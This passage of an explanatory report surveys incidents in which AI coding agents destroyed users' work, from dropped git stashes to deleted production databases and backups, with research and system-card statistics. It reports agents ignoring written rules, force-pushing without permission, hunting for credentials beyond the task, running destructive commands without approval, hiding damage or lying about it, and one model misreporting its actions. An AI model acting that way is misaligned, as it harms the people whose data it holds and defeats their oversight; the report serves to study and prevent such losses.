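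The thread contains no logs, so it isn't clear which commands Codex ran. The reflog was empty, so either the user had never committed the newer work, or the copying also replaced the `.git` folder and its reflog.

### Stashed work

In issue 22638, Claude Code deleted three days of stashed work by running `git stash drop`. The project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, explicitly prohibited this. The agent later said that it gets focused on solving the problem and skips checking the rules. That explanation is plausible, but the model wrote it after the fact, and it is not a record of what caused the command.

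The work was probably still recoverable when it was deleted, although Zhong and colleagues describe it as permanently deleted. If the stash was a few days old, the user had more than a week to find its commit before Git's ordinary clean-up could delete it.

On March 28, 2026, about two and a half hours into a Cursor session, 45 edited files suddenly reverted to their last committed state. The agent kept working on the old versions, apparently without noticing. The user reported this in a thread titled *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* and described all uncommitted changes as lost. But a stash had saved them. Somebody dropped the stash before anyone realized that it mattered, but `git fsck` still found its commit, with the changes to all 45 files.

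The thread documents the incident well. The stash commit dates from 22:05:10, and the reflog has a reset one second later under the same "git stash" identity, so a single `git stash` probably did both. The editor's Git extension detected edited files at 22:05:07 and a clean folder at 22:05:12, but its log has no stash command. During those seconds the agent was only reading and searching files. The user had also suspected that Cursor stashes files when it summarizes a long conversation, but ruled this out after trying to reproduce it on 13 edited files.

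Cursor's staff replied that checkpoints don't use Git and that some internal operation of the editor had apparently run the command. So this loss, like the vanishing folder, looks like a bug in the harness rather than a bad decision by a model. The user had Cursor's agent collect most of the evidence, but others could check it by comparing the timestamps and object IDs with each other.

### Unpushed commits and the `.git` folder

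In issue 34327, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard` twice on startup, discarding unpushed commits and uncommitted work, and then described a safety hook that had never existed. The commits would still have been recoverable through the reflog, but any unstaged edits were gone.

*Some things are never truly lost* (2026), an account of recovering two weeks of deleted work from Git, concludes that nearly every Git operation that looks destructive damages only references. That is right for commits, but it is bad advice for anyone with unstaged edits, as most of the people above had.

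In issue 34514, Claude Code deleted `.git` along with at least 76 unpushed commits while the sandbox was switched off. It then silently discarded all of the code during a rebase meant to recover the project.

Other agents have also deleted version history. During an unattended Cursor session, the agent deleted about 90% of a project's files, including `.git`. The user had disabled Cursor's protection against file deletion but recovered the project, judging by the account's title. According to issue 19729 on its tracker, Gemini CLI removed a `.git.bak` folder containing local commit history during a clean-up. The folder could be recovered only from a ZFS snapshot.

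*Cursor deleted all files in directory*, from March 2025, is weaker evidence because the chat showed no deletion. The user's whole folder disappeared mid-conversation, along with the local Git history, and the agent began failing to edit files that were no longer there. Restoring a checkpoint brought back only the two files edited in that conversation.

Developers can sometimes rebuild lost commit history from records outside Git. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes how the developer whose backup branch was rewritten by `git filter-repo` at first recovered only files. After three more days of work, the developer had a tool that rebuilt the commits too, by replaying the logged file edits and Git commands in order. The tool works only for projects that Claude Code created from start to finish, because the logs don't include edits made by hand.

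### Deletions recorded as ordinary commits

Some of the most alarming reports involve no permanent loss. A developer who ran ten Claude Code sessions on one repository found 876 files, about 181,000 lines, listed as untracked. *claude code ate my repo* attributes this to the index that all ten sessions shared. Something corrupted the index, and an automatic `git add` then created a new one containing a single file. When the session ended, another script committed that index, and Git recorded every missing file as deleted.

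No person had asked for the deletion or model chosen it. A third script had an AI write the commit message, which read "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files." The message described the change accurately enough and would have looked harmless to anyone reading the history. The files were still on disk, and the previous commit had all of them, so recovery took one checkout.

*When an Agent Deletes Itself* (Bob, 2026), written in the voice of the autonomous agent responsible, describes a similar commit that the agent pushed to a server in March 2026. The agent's task was to add a feature to its own software, but the commit deleted 11,632 files, including its notes, task files and journal. According to Bob, a program that runs checks before each commit had marked the files as deleted in the index although they were still on disk, and a broad `git add` then made the deletions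 real. The role of `git add` is doubtful, because `git add -A` would normally put files that still exist back into the index. A plain commit would have been enough to record the deletions.

Erik, the person who looks after the agent, reset the branch to a good commit and force-pushed it. But the agent was still running, and its copy of the repository still had the bad commits. Those commits built on the good one, so the next session could push them again without force. Erik had to repeat the repair and this time reset the agent's copy too.

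In an August 2026 case described by a developer at Karakun, a software company, Claude Code wrote a script to clean up a build configuration file, and then a test for it. The script ran as soon as it was imported, so when the test imported it, the script cloned two real repositories, broke their configuration files and pushed the result to both `main` branches.

Claude Code then tried to undo the broken commits with `git revert`, but it was working in shallow clones, copies that contained only the latest commit. With no earlier commit to compare against, Git treated the latest one as having created every file in the project, so reverting it deleted them all. Claude Code had used the `--no-commit` option, which allows time to review a change before committing it, but it committed the deletions without checking them. The push removed 151 files from one branch and 723 from the other.

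The agent restored both branches from full clones before telling the developer anything. No data was permanently lost, but one of the bad commits had triggered a deployment of the live website. The build failed, so the old version stayed up. If the build had succeeded, visitors could have found a broken site, and restoring the files in Git would not by itself have fixed it.

### Force-pushes

Force-pushes are more dangerous than these commits because they can remove the good version from the server's branch. The reported cases are mostly about broken rules, though, and the losses seem small. In issue 25472, Claude Code amended a commit and force-pushed it without permission, against rules in its memory file. The old commit would have stayed in the local reflog.

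Issue 32476 is more serious because the branch belonged to another contributor. Claude Code rebased their pull request and force-pushed the result, again against its instructions. The contributor's commits probably survived in their own clone, and a rebase normally preserves the changes in some form, so the force-push may have caused more confusion and repair work than loss of code.

Two weeks after the deletions, the Karakun developer had a near miss in another repository. Claude Code amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`. Git rejected the push, and Claude Code immediately pushed again with plain `--force`, without fetching the branch to see why. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only the agent's own earlier commit.

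## Reported losses in which the backups went too

A recent copy on another machine would have been enough to recover from most of the losses so far. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both had backups of their live databases with a cloud host, but in each case an agent removed the backups along with the data in a few steps, at least as far as the customer could see. The people who ran the two databases published detailed accounts soon afterwards, and PocketOS's host published its own.

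### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On the night of February 26, Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, while helping Alexey Grigorev move a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

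They were using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real servers, networks and databases it manages. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and shows what would change, and `terraform apply` makes the changes. `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file, so what it deletes depends on which state file Terraform is using.

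Grigorev already managed the course platform with Terraform, and he added the new website to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he combined them anyway, so a Terraform mistake on the new site could damage the course platform.

At about 10 p.m. Grigorev had Claude Code run `plan` and then `apply`. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of any existing resources and started creating everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked the agent why, and cancelled the command. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.

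Grigorev told Claude to work out which resources were new, using AWS's command-line tool, and to delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, but he didn't notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources.

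The reasoning would have been sound for the state file from that evening, which should have listed only the duplicates. But Terraform was using the old file, which listed the production system. Grigorev let the command run because the argument seemed logical to him too. Terraform deleted the database, the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the machine that administrators used to log in.

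Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for somebody to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions a Terraform command with auto-approve, an option that skips that confirmation. The list would have included the production database, although someone working at 11 at night might not have read it closely.

The agent could have deleted the database at any time that evening, because the AWS login allowed it. But `terraform destroy` would not have affected the courses before Grigorev supplied the old state file. He meant the file to make the clean-up safer, but it led Terraform to the production database.

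Grigorev then looked for the backups. Amazon's managed database service took an automated snapshot at 2 a.m. every night, but the console showed none. The event log still listed the latest backup, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. AWS deletes a database's automated snapshots along with the database unless the deletion request specifies otherwise, which Terraform doesn't do by default. Grigorev had expected them to survive. Manual snapshots normally do, but he mentions none.

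Around midnight Grigorev opened a support ticket and upgraded to a plan that promised a reply within an hour for production incidents, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support answered in about 40 minutes. It confirmed that the deletion request covered the database and every snapshot, but it also found a snapshot on Amazon's side that he could not see. After a phone call of 40 to 60 minutes, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. Grigorev used the wait to rebuild the rest of the system.

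About 24 hours after the deletion, the missing snapshot appeared in Grigorev's console, and he created a new database from it. One table had 1,943,200 rows. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m. on the day of the deletion, it lacked about 21 hours of submissions, but Grigorev reports that all the homework was visible.

He doesn't explain why AWS still had the snapshot, or whether another customer could expect the same help. While he waited, he planned how he might rebuild the data for the course then running, and expected the data from older courses to be permanently lost.

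Grigorev blames himself for delegating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` to the agent, relying on backups without fully testing a restore, and having too few safeguards against deleting the database. That is fair, but the agent also deserves blame. It replaced one state file with another and then ran `destroy`, Terraform's most destructive command, apparently without checking what the new file listed. Most experienced engineers would have checked. Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform does not manage and a nightly restore test, and he now runs Terraform commands himself.

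### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) dates the post to April 25, the day after the deletion.

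On that Friday afternoon, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could do anything more. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume. Railway's server did not ask for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

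When Crane asked the agent why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume ID. If this after-the-fact explanation is accurate, the agent was wrong both about which data the volume held and about whether it was allowed to delete anything.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

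Crane restored the database, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the companies, which were his customers, reconstruct reservations from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them.

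Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". When Crane published the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway says PocketOS got all its data back. Abdelwahab writes that Railway makes off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up backups. Railway says the customer's own backups only looked unavailable, because deleting the volume in its system also deleted the entries for them.

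The two accounts are compatible because Crane reported what he could find in the first 30 hours, and Railway wrote after the restore. Railway's post is the better source for how the case ended, so it would be wrong to cite PocketOS as having permanently lost three months of data. But the disaster backups were of no use to Crane during those 30 hours because he didn't know they existed.

Abdelwahab doesn't say how long the restore took or whether the data came from the customer's backups or from the disaster copies. Railway now delays deleting backups as well as volumes, which suggests that the old request did more than hide them. PocketOS had taken new bookings on the three-month-old database in the meantime, so somebody presumably had to merge those with the recovered data.

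### The dispute over PocketOS

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He blames Railway's architecture more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

Crane complains that Cursor advertises protections that failed. Its documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and Crane had added his own safety rules to the project. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. A Cursor employee attributed that to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan.

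The rule the PocketOS agent quoted in its confession was narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive Git commands, such as force-pushes and hard resets, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through a web request violated the spirit of that rule, as the agent later acknowledged, but a filter for dangerous Git commands would not have blocked the request.

Railway has changed its API so that it no longer deletes volumes at once, largely conceding that it should not have done so. The two sides disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", with no way to limit it to certain operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but admits that Railway's token page made account-wide access, which PocketOS's token had, the easiest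 choice.

Crane was therefore wrong that nobody could narrow a token, and one limited to staging should have failed on a production volume. He has a better case that tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations. He needed one that could change domains but not delete databases, and none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list is described that way. The closest option is a login system with finer permissions, which Railway designed for third-party apps.

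Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about Railway's MCP server, which lets agents manage a customer's Railway account. Railway had promoted the server the day before the deletion, and Crane argues that it has the same weak permissions. Abdelwahab replies that it uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and leaves no token on disk. The agent had called an older part of the API directly and hadn't used the MCP server.

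Abdelwahab accepts that the agent chose on its own to delete the volume, but adds that "None of this is a knock on agents". That is an odd conclusion, because the agent went looking for a credential nobody had given it, which would raise questions if a contractor did it.

Crane says little about PocketOS's part in the loss. The company had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* includes a defense of the customer, comparing the missing safeguards to a car without airbags and questioning whether the driver is at fault for the accident. The comparison is fair for the token, because the customer had little reason to suspect how much it could do, but less fair for the backups, since Railway warned in its documentation that deleting a volume would also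 delete its backups. Crane now advises other Railway customers not to rely on volume backups as their only copy.

Several separate changes would each have prevented most of the damage, so it makes little sense to look for one culprit. The agent could have stopped and asked, PocketOS could have used a staging-only token or kept a nightly copy with another company, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. The token and the outside copy matter most for a customer deciding what to do next, because the customer can arrange both without waiting for Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

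### An edit without a working backup

The loss of a season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge* is less clearly a case of an agent deleting backups, because the program director blamed a failed backup system. Recutting the season from raw footage saved the filming but none of the editors' original work.

### A home directory deleted during a backup

In August 2026 a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` to remove it. That folder was the user's profile, where Windows keeps documents, desktop files and program settings.

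The agent told the user, "Sorry, typo." It was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users/harih` and `C:\Users\harih` are two names for the same folder. It apparently expected the Windows form and mistook the Unix-style path for a stray copy.

The user wrote that the agent had wiped "my entire drive", but the command covers only the profile. That is still a serious loss, because `rm` doesn't move files to the Windows Recycle Bin, and a profile usually contains Claude Code's session logs, the kind of logs the developer in the opening case used to rebuild a project. If the agent had saved the new backup anywhere in the profile, the command would have deleted that too. There is no sign that the user recovered the files.

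Another developer lost a 700 GB home directory that month while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a collision between variables and suggests that an automatic switch to a lesser model, Opus 4.8, may have contributed.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* gives the exact count and traces the loss to a clean-up script the agent had written.

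SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analyzing historical stock-options data. Part of the work was to rebuild a test environment containing junctions, which are Windows entries that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. A safe deletion removes the junction and leaves its target alone. The agent's script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

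In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Cross (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." A bug in the script seems a more likely cause than the one Cross presents, which is that the agent misunderstood what it was allowed to touch. The agent may well have been trying to delete only the copy, but parts of the copy led back to the original. A stricter instruction would not have fixed such a bug.

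The script also damaged the project's Git database so badly that the developer could not recover the history. Git stores its objects as files, and the surviving commits may depend on objects the script deleted. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something": Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files), notes that the deleted data included some that could have helped to reverse the deletion.

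Reddit users criticized the developer for having no remote backup. One push to a server beforehand would have saved the committed history. The story is based on the developer's report, and TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes the deletion as alleged. The mechanism is plausible, since people have written scripts that mishandle links in the same way.

### William Baude's lecture notes

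William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, went to lunch while Claude was updating the page numbers in his old lecture notes. The fullest report, Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), describes a screenshot he posted on November 6. In it, Claude admits to deleting a file named as the final Fall 2026 syllabus and all the class notes from 2023 in the top-level folder. Claude had found one wrong page reference and had failed to correct it.

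According to this account, Claude admitted causing the loss before Baude discovered it. It told him it had not restored anything yet and asked whether he could recover the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try.

Baude did get everything back through Dropbox. Cross credits Dropbox's version history, but does not quote Baude on the point, and the other reports name only Dropbox. Because the files were missing, not altered, Baude may have restored them from Dropbox's list of deleted files. Either feature would have worked because Dropbox keeps deleted files for a while, usually at least 30 days. An extra copy in Dropbox would not have been enough by itself, since a synced folder copies deletions to the server as well as edits.

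Cross also writes that Dropbox's history was well out of Claude's reach, but that isn't established, because nobody has published which version of Claude Baude used or what access it had. If anything, Claude's offer to attempt the recovery suggests that it could reach the history, since an agent that can use somebody's Dropbox account to restore files may also be able to delete them there permanently. The recovery was quick. Cross dates the deletion to November 4, and by November 6 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* was reporting that Baude had the files back.

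### The cases compared

| Case | What the agent deleted | Where other copies were | Could the agent reach them? | What restored the data | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The production database and its automated snapshots | A snapshot on Amazon's side that the customer could not see | No | AWS restored the snapshot | About 24 hours |
| PocketOS | The production volume and, as far as the customer could see, its backups | Railway's off-site disaster backups, and one backup three months old | Apparently not the disaster backups, unclear for the old backup | Railway recovered the database | More than 30 hours |
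| *The Challenge*, Sweden | The finished edit of a season | Raw footage only, because the backup system had failed | There was no working backup to reach | The team had to recut the season | Unclear |
| Windows home directory | The user's whole profile | None known | Yes, for anything stored in the profile | No known recovery | Not applicable |
| 48,000 files | The live project and part of its Git database | No remote copy | Yes, for the local Git history | No known recovery | Not applicable |
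| William Baude | The current syllabus and the 2023 class notes | Deleted files kept by Dropbox | Unclear | Baude restored them through Dropbox | Two days at most |

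## How often agents do this, why, and what instructions and filters prevent

The cases so far show how agents destroy work but not how often, because people post about the sessions that went wrong, not the rest. The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected are good evidence of what kinds of harm agents do and why, but for the same reason they don't show how likely a session is to end in a loss.

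### What the 290 reports contain

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 come from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's list of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

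They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no confirmed harm. To label causes and effects, they read 100 reports themselves, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed and corrected its output.

In the 207 incidents and exploits, writes make up 44% of the harms, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. So agents overwrite files slightly more often than they delete them, for example by replacing working code with placeholders or emptying a file. A recycle bin doesn't help after an overwrite, because the file is still in place with the wrong contents and the user needs an earlier version.

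In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the project's Git history is no help either.

Among cases where the report makes clear whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial ones). 31% were easy to reverse, often with a single Git command, and 29% took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring from a backup. The unrecoverable cases may include some leaked passwords and keys, which a backup can't make secret again.

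Agents often don't tell users about the damage. In 68% of the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it lied about what it had done. Most users noticed at once, but about 10% found out only later, when a copy that expires after a day or two may already be gone.

### Why these are not failure rates

The reports don't include the total number of sessions, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Deletions appear in 39% of the reports, but the share of sessions with a deletion could be below 1%. Claude Code may have 97 reports to Gemini's 32 because it has more users, or users who file more issues, so the counts don't show that it is three times as dangerous.

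Somebody who gets a file back with one command has little reason to write about it, so the true share of unrecoverable losses is probably below 40%. Some reports may also blame an agent for damage that something else caused, as happened with the ten-minute resets in issue 40710.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks in which one developer let three agent tools edit a personal repository every day. Logs of 74 Claude Code sessions contained 19 attempted recursive deletions (`rm -rf`), about one for every four sessions, and four attempted force-pushes. Many recursive deletions only clear out a build folder. Agents seem to use these dangerous commands routinely, and most uses seem to do no harm.

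### What causes the losses

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports. The counts below overlap because one report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | An agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Told to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
| Incorrect use of a tool, including faulty paths | 27 | An agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which the shell reads as the home directory, and deleted the home directory |
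| Instructions ignored | 38 | Claude Code dropped three days of stashed work although `CLAUDE.md` prohibited it |
| Instructions lost | 28 | The harness shortened a long session, and the user's instruction was no longer in what the model could see |
| Fixed policies | 130 | A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicates, and it later deleted 90% of the project |
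| Automatic approval | 80 | Users let every command run because a session can otherwise mean hundreds of prompts |

Agents can lose instructions through compaction. When a session grows longer than the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out a rule from the first message. A model that follows instructions more reliably would not fix this, because the rule is no longer in its input.

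A fixed policy that decides in advance which files an agent may touch doesn't work well, because tasks vary too much. By default, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write anywhere in the project, so it can discard uncommitted work. Stricter settings interfere with legitimate tasks, so people turn them off and may not turn them back on.

Few of the reports involve attackers. In 21 of them, the model followed instructions that somebody had planted in a file, web page or GitHub issue, a technique called prompt injection. Most of the rest look like accidents, so simple protections have a better chance of working, because the agent isn't trying to get around them.

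The researchers blame the harness in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review in 105. This ranking is less informative than it looks, because a harness counts as a cause if its protections failed to stop the model's mistake, and because 83 of the reports are of weaknesses, many of which are presumably gaps in a harness that had not yet caused any loss.

### Agents that guess

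Many of the losses began with a vague request, such as to undo an abandoned idea or clean something up. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested how much vagueness matters. Ji, Zhang and colleagues built 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. Several are Git operations covered above: deleting stale branches, dropping an old stash, resetting a branch, cleaning generated files and removing a worktree.

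Each task had one correct action, and only the wording of the request changed. It varied in three ways:

- how clearly it stated the intended action (four levels)
- how exactly it identified the target, from a full name to something like "the old one" (four levels)
- whether the action would affect a contained area or a shared, live system (two levels)

That gives 32 wordings for each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The agents worked in isolated containers without asking for confirmation. After each run, a program compared the files and services with their earlier state. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent changed the right thing and nothing else.

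When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness, by changing the wrong object, doing more than the task needed, or both. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent stopped or asked a question, the figure is 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract omits that the higher range covers only runs in which the agent acted, so that range is easy to misquote.

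How precisely the target was identified made the largest difference. With an exact name, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest reference, only 8.6% were, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1%. Unclear intent had a smaller effect. Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%).

Naming the exact branch, stash or folder is probably the easiest protection in this section, but it isn't complete. Even with an exact target, the agents exceeded the scope of the task in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Some of those runs may have done no damage, since the test also counts an unnecessarily broad command aimed at the right object as exceeding the scope.

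The models differed in how often they asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one in 38% to 45% of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. The rate also varied with the harness, as Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it.

The paper describes its rates as a lower bound, which is hard to accept because three quarters of the wordings deliberately leave the target unclear, and real users are probably more precise. The tested models were also mostly small and are no longer current. The comparison between exact and vague targets is more useful than the absolute rates.

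### What OpenAI measures in its own models

A laboratory can run the same test many times, so it can calculate how often an agent fails. OpenAI publishes some of these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

Codex users complained in 2025 that the agent reverted edits it hadn't made. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. To correct this, OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits during the task, then rewarded the coding model for leaving them alone. On a new test of whether a model preserves such edits, scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OwnYourAI's copy of the results.

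GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 at its launch in April 2026. An analysis of that launch, *GPT-5.5* (2026), also reports a lower score of 0.52, up from 0.18, on "perfect reversion", which means undoing its own changes without destroying the user's. Agents failed at this in several of the reported losses, including one in which a Cursor agent erased three days of work while undoing an abandoned idea. It would be unwise to let a model that scores 0.52 undo its own edits in a folder that also contains uncommitted work.

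GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving the user's edits alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 0.83 for Sol and 0.88 for GPT-5.5 on the same test. OpenAI had stopped using the extra cautious prompts that helped earlier models. Both models scored 0.44 on finishing the task correctly while also preserving the edits. The edits in the test are designed to cause trouble, so the scores are not rates for everyday use.

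OpenAI also found that Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without approval. It later reported that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost.

After the July release, users reported that Sol had deleted a production database and most of the files on a Mac. OpenAI said home directories were deleted because the model tried to point the home directory variable to a temporary folder, but then deleted the real home directory by mistake. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), every reported deletion happened in Codex's full-access mode, without its sandbox or approval prompts. This is one blogger's count of public complaints, but it is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, since a sandbox limited to the project would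 have kept the agent out of the rest of the home directory.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that gave models deliberately confusing instructions in workplace programs such as email and project management. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took none.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, letting each model produce the next turn in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). At those rates, someone who gives an agent 50 requests a day would run into one such action about every three working weeks with Sol and every six with Astra. This estimate is very rough, because the flags include many things besides deletion, such as uploading private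 data, and OpenAI's staff use agents differently from other people.

Two details make Astra's results less reassuring. Its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, although the gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks. Astra was also flagged more often for searching for credentials, and the PocketOS deletion began with such a search.

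Newer models don't always improve on this. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that OpenAI cancelled the model's release in September after internal tests in which it acted without permission and misreported what it had done. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, so Astra's figures are already for an older model. A protection that depends on the model's good behavior needs rechecking after every upgrade. All of these numbers are for OpenAI's models, but Claude was involved in many of the losses described above.

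### Written rules

Most people first try telling the agent not to do it. They add a line such as "never run `git reset --hard`" to `CLAUDE.md`, or to `AGENTS.md`, a similar file that other agents read.

This has almost no downside at first, but people add rules after each mistake and rarely remove any. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's main rule file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. Once the file had a length cap, the rules moved into other files, and the total roughly tripled over the six weeks. This growth may matter less than it seems, since an experiment across 1,650 sessions, which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, found that a file's length had no significant effect on how well agents followed it.

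Rules fail when the model ignores them or compaction removes them from its context, and these failures contributed to 56 of the 290 reports. Rules also fail when they are too narrow. PocketOS's rule against destructive Git commands did not cover deleting a database volume.

Rules may prevent some losses, but the reports don't show how many, because nobody files an issue when an agent obeys a rule. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Sol's rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero when it received a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI trains its models to follow that kind of policy, though, so a line that a user adds to a project file may be less effective.

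Some harnesses repeat the rules so that agents don't stop following them as a session goes on. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a harness that inserts a short reminder when the agent is about to make a relevant decision, rather than relying on a message from hours earlier.

When a written rule can be turned into an automatic check, the check usually works better. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites ContextCov, a tool that turns written instructions into checks, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. That is still too low to rely on for preventing deletion. A written rule is still worth having because it takes a minute to write and can tell the agent what to do instead, such as committing or stashing before any reset.

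### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user agrees to a command. It can stop any mistake the user recognizes in time, including kinds that nobody thought to write a rule about. But a long session can involve hundreds of prompts that each need the user's attention, and an agent that has to wait for each answer can't work overnight.

Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely. Many people eventually turn the prompts off, and this automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports.

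Reading an approval prompt closely doesn't always help either. The prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the files, and Zhong and colleagues count 31 reports in which this left users unable to judge whether to approve it. If the agent asks to run a script, the user sees only the script's name. The clean-up script that deleted 48,000 files through Windows junctions would have looked harmless in a prompt, and probably would have looked harmless to most people who read its code. Alexey Grigorev knew what `terraform destroy` does, but he didn't know that the agent had swapped the state file.

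Approval prompts are most useful when they are rare. A user can let the agent read files, edit code and run tests freely, and require approval only for the few commands that discard work or change a live system. Ji and colleagues likewise recommend keeping a person involved for deployment and infrastructure, where their agents exceeded the task's scope in 60% to 77% of all runs. Before approving one of these commands, the user should know where there is another copy of the affected data. If there isn't one, it is better to make one first than to examine the command more closely.

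### Command filters and hooks

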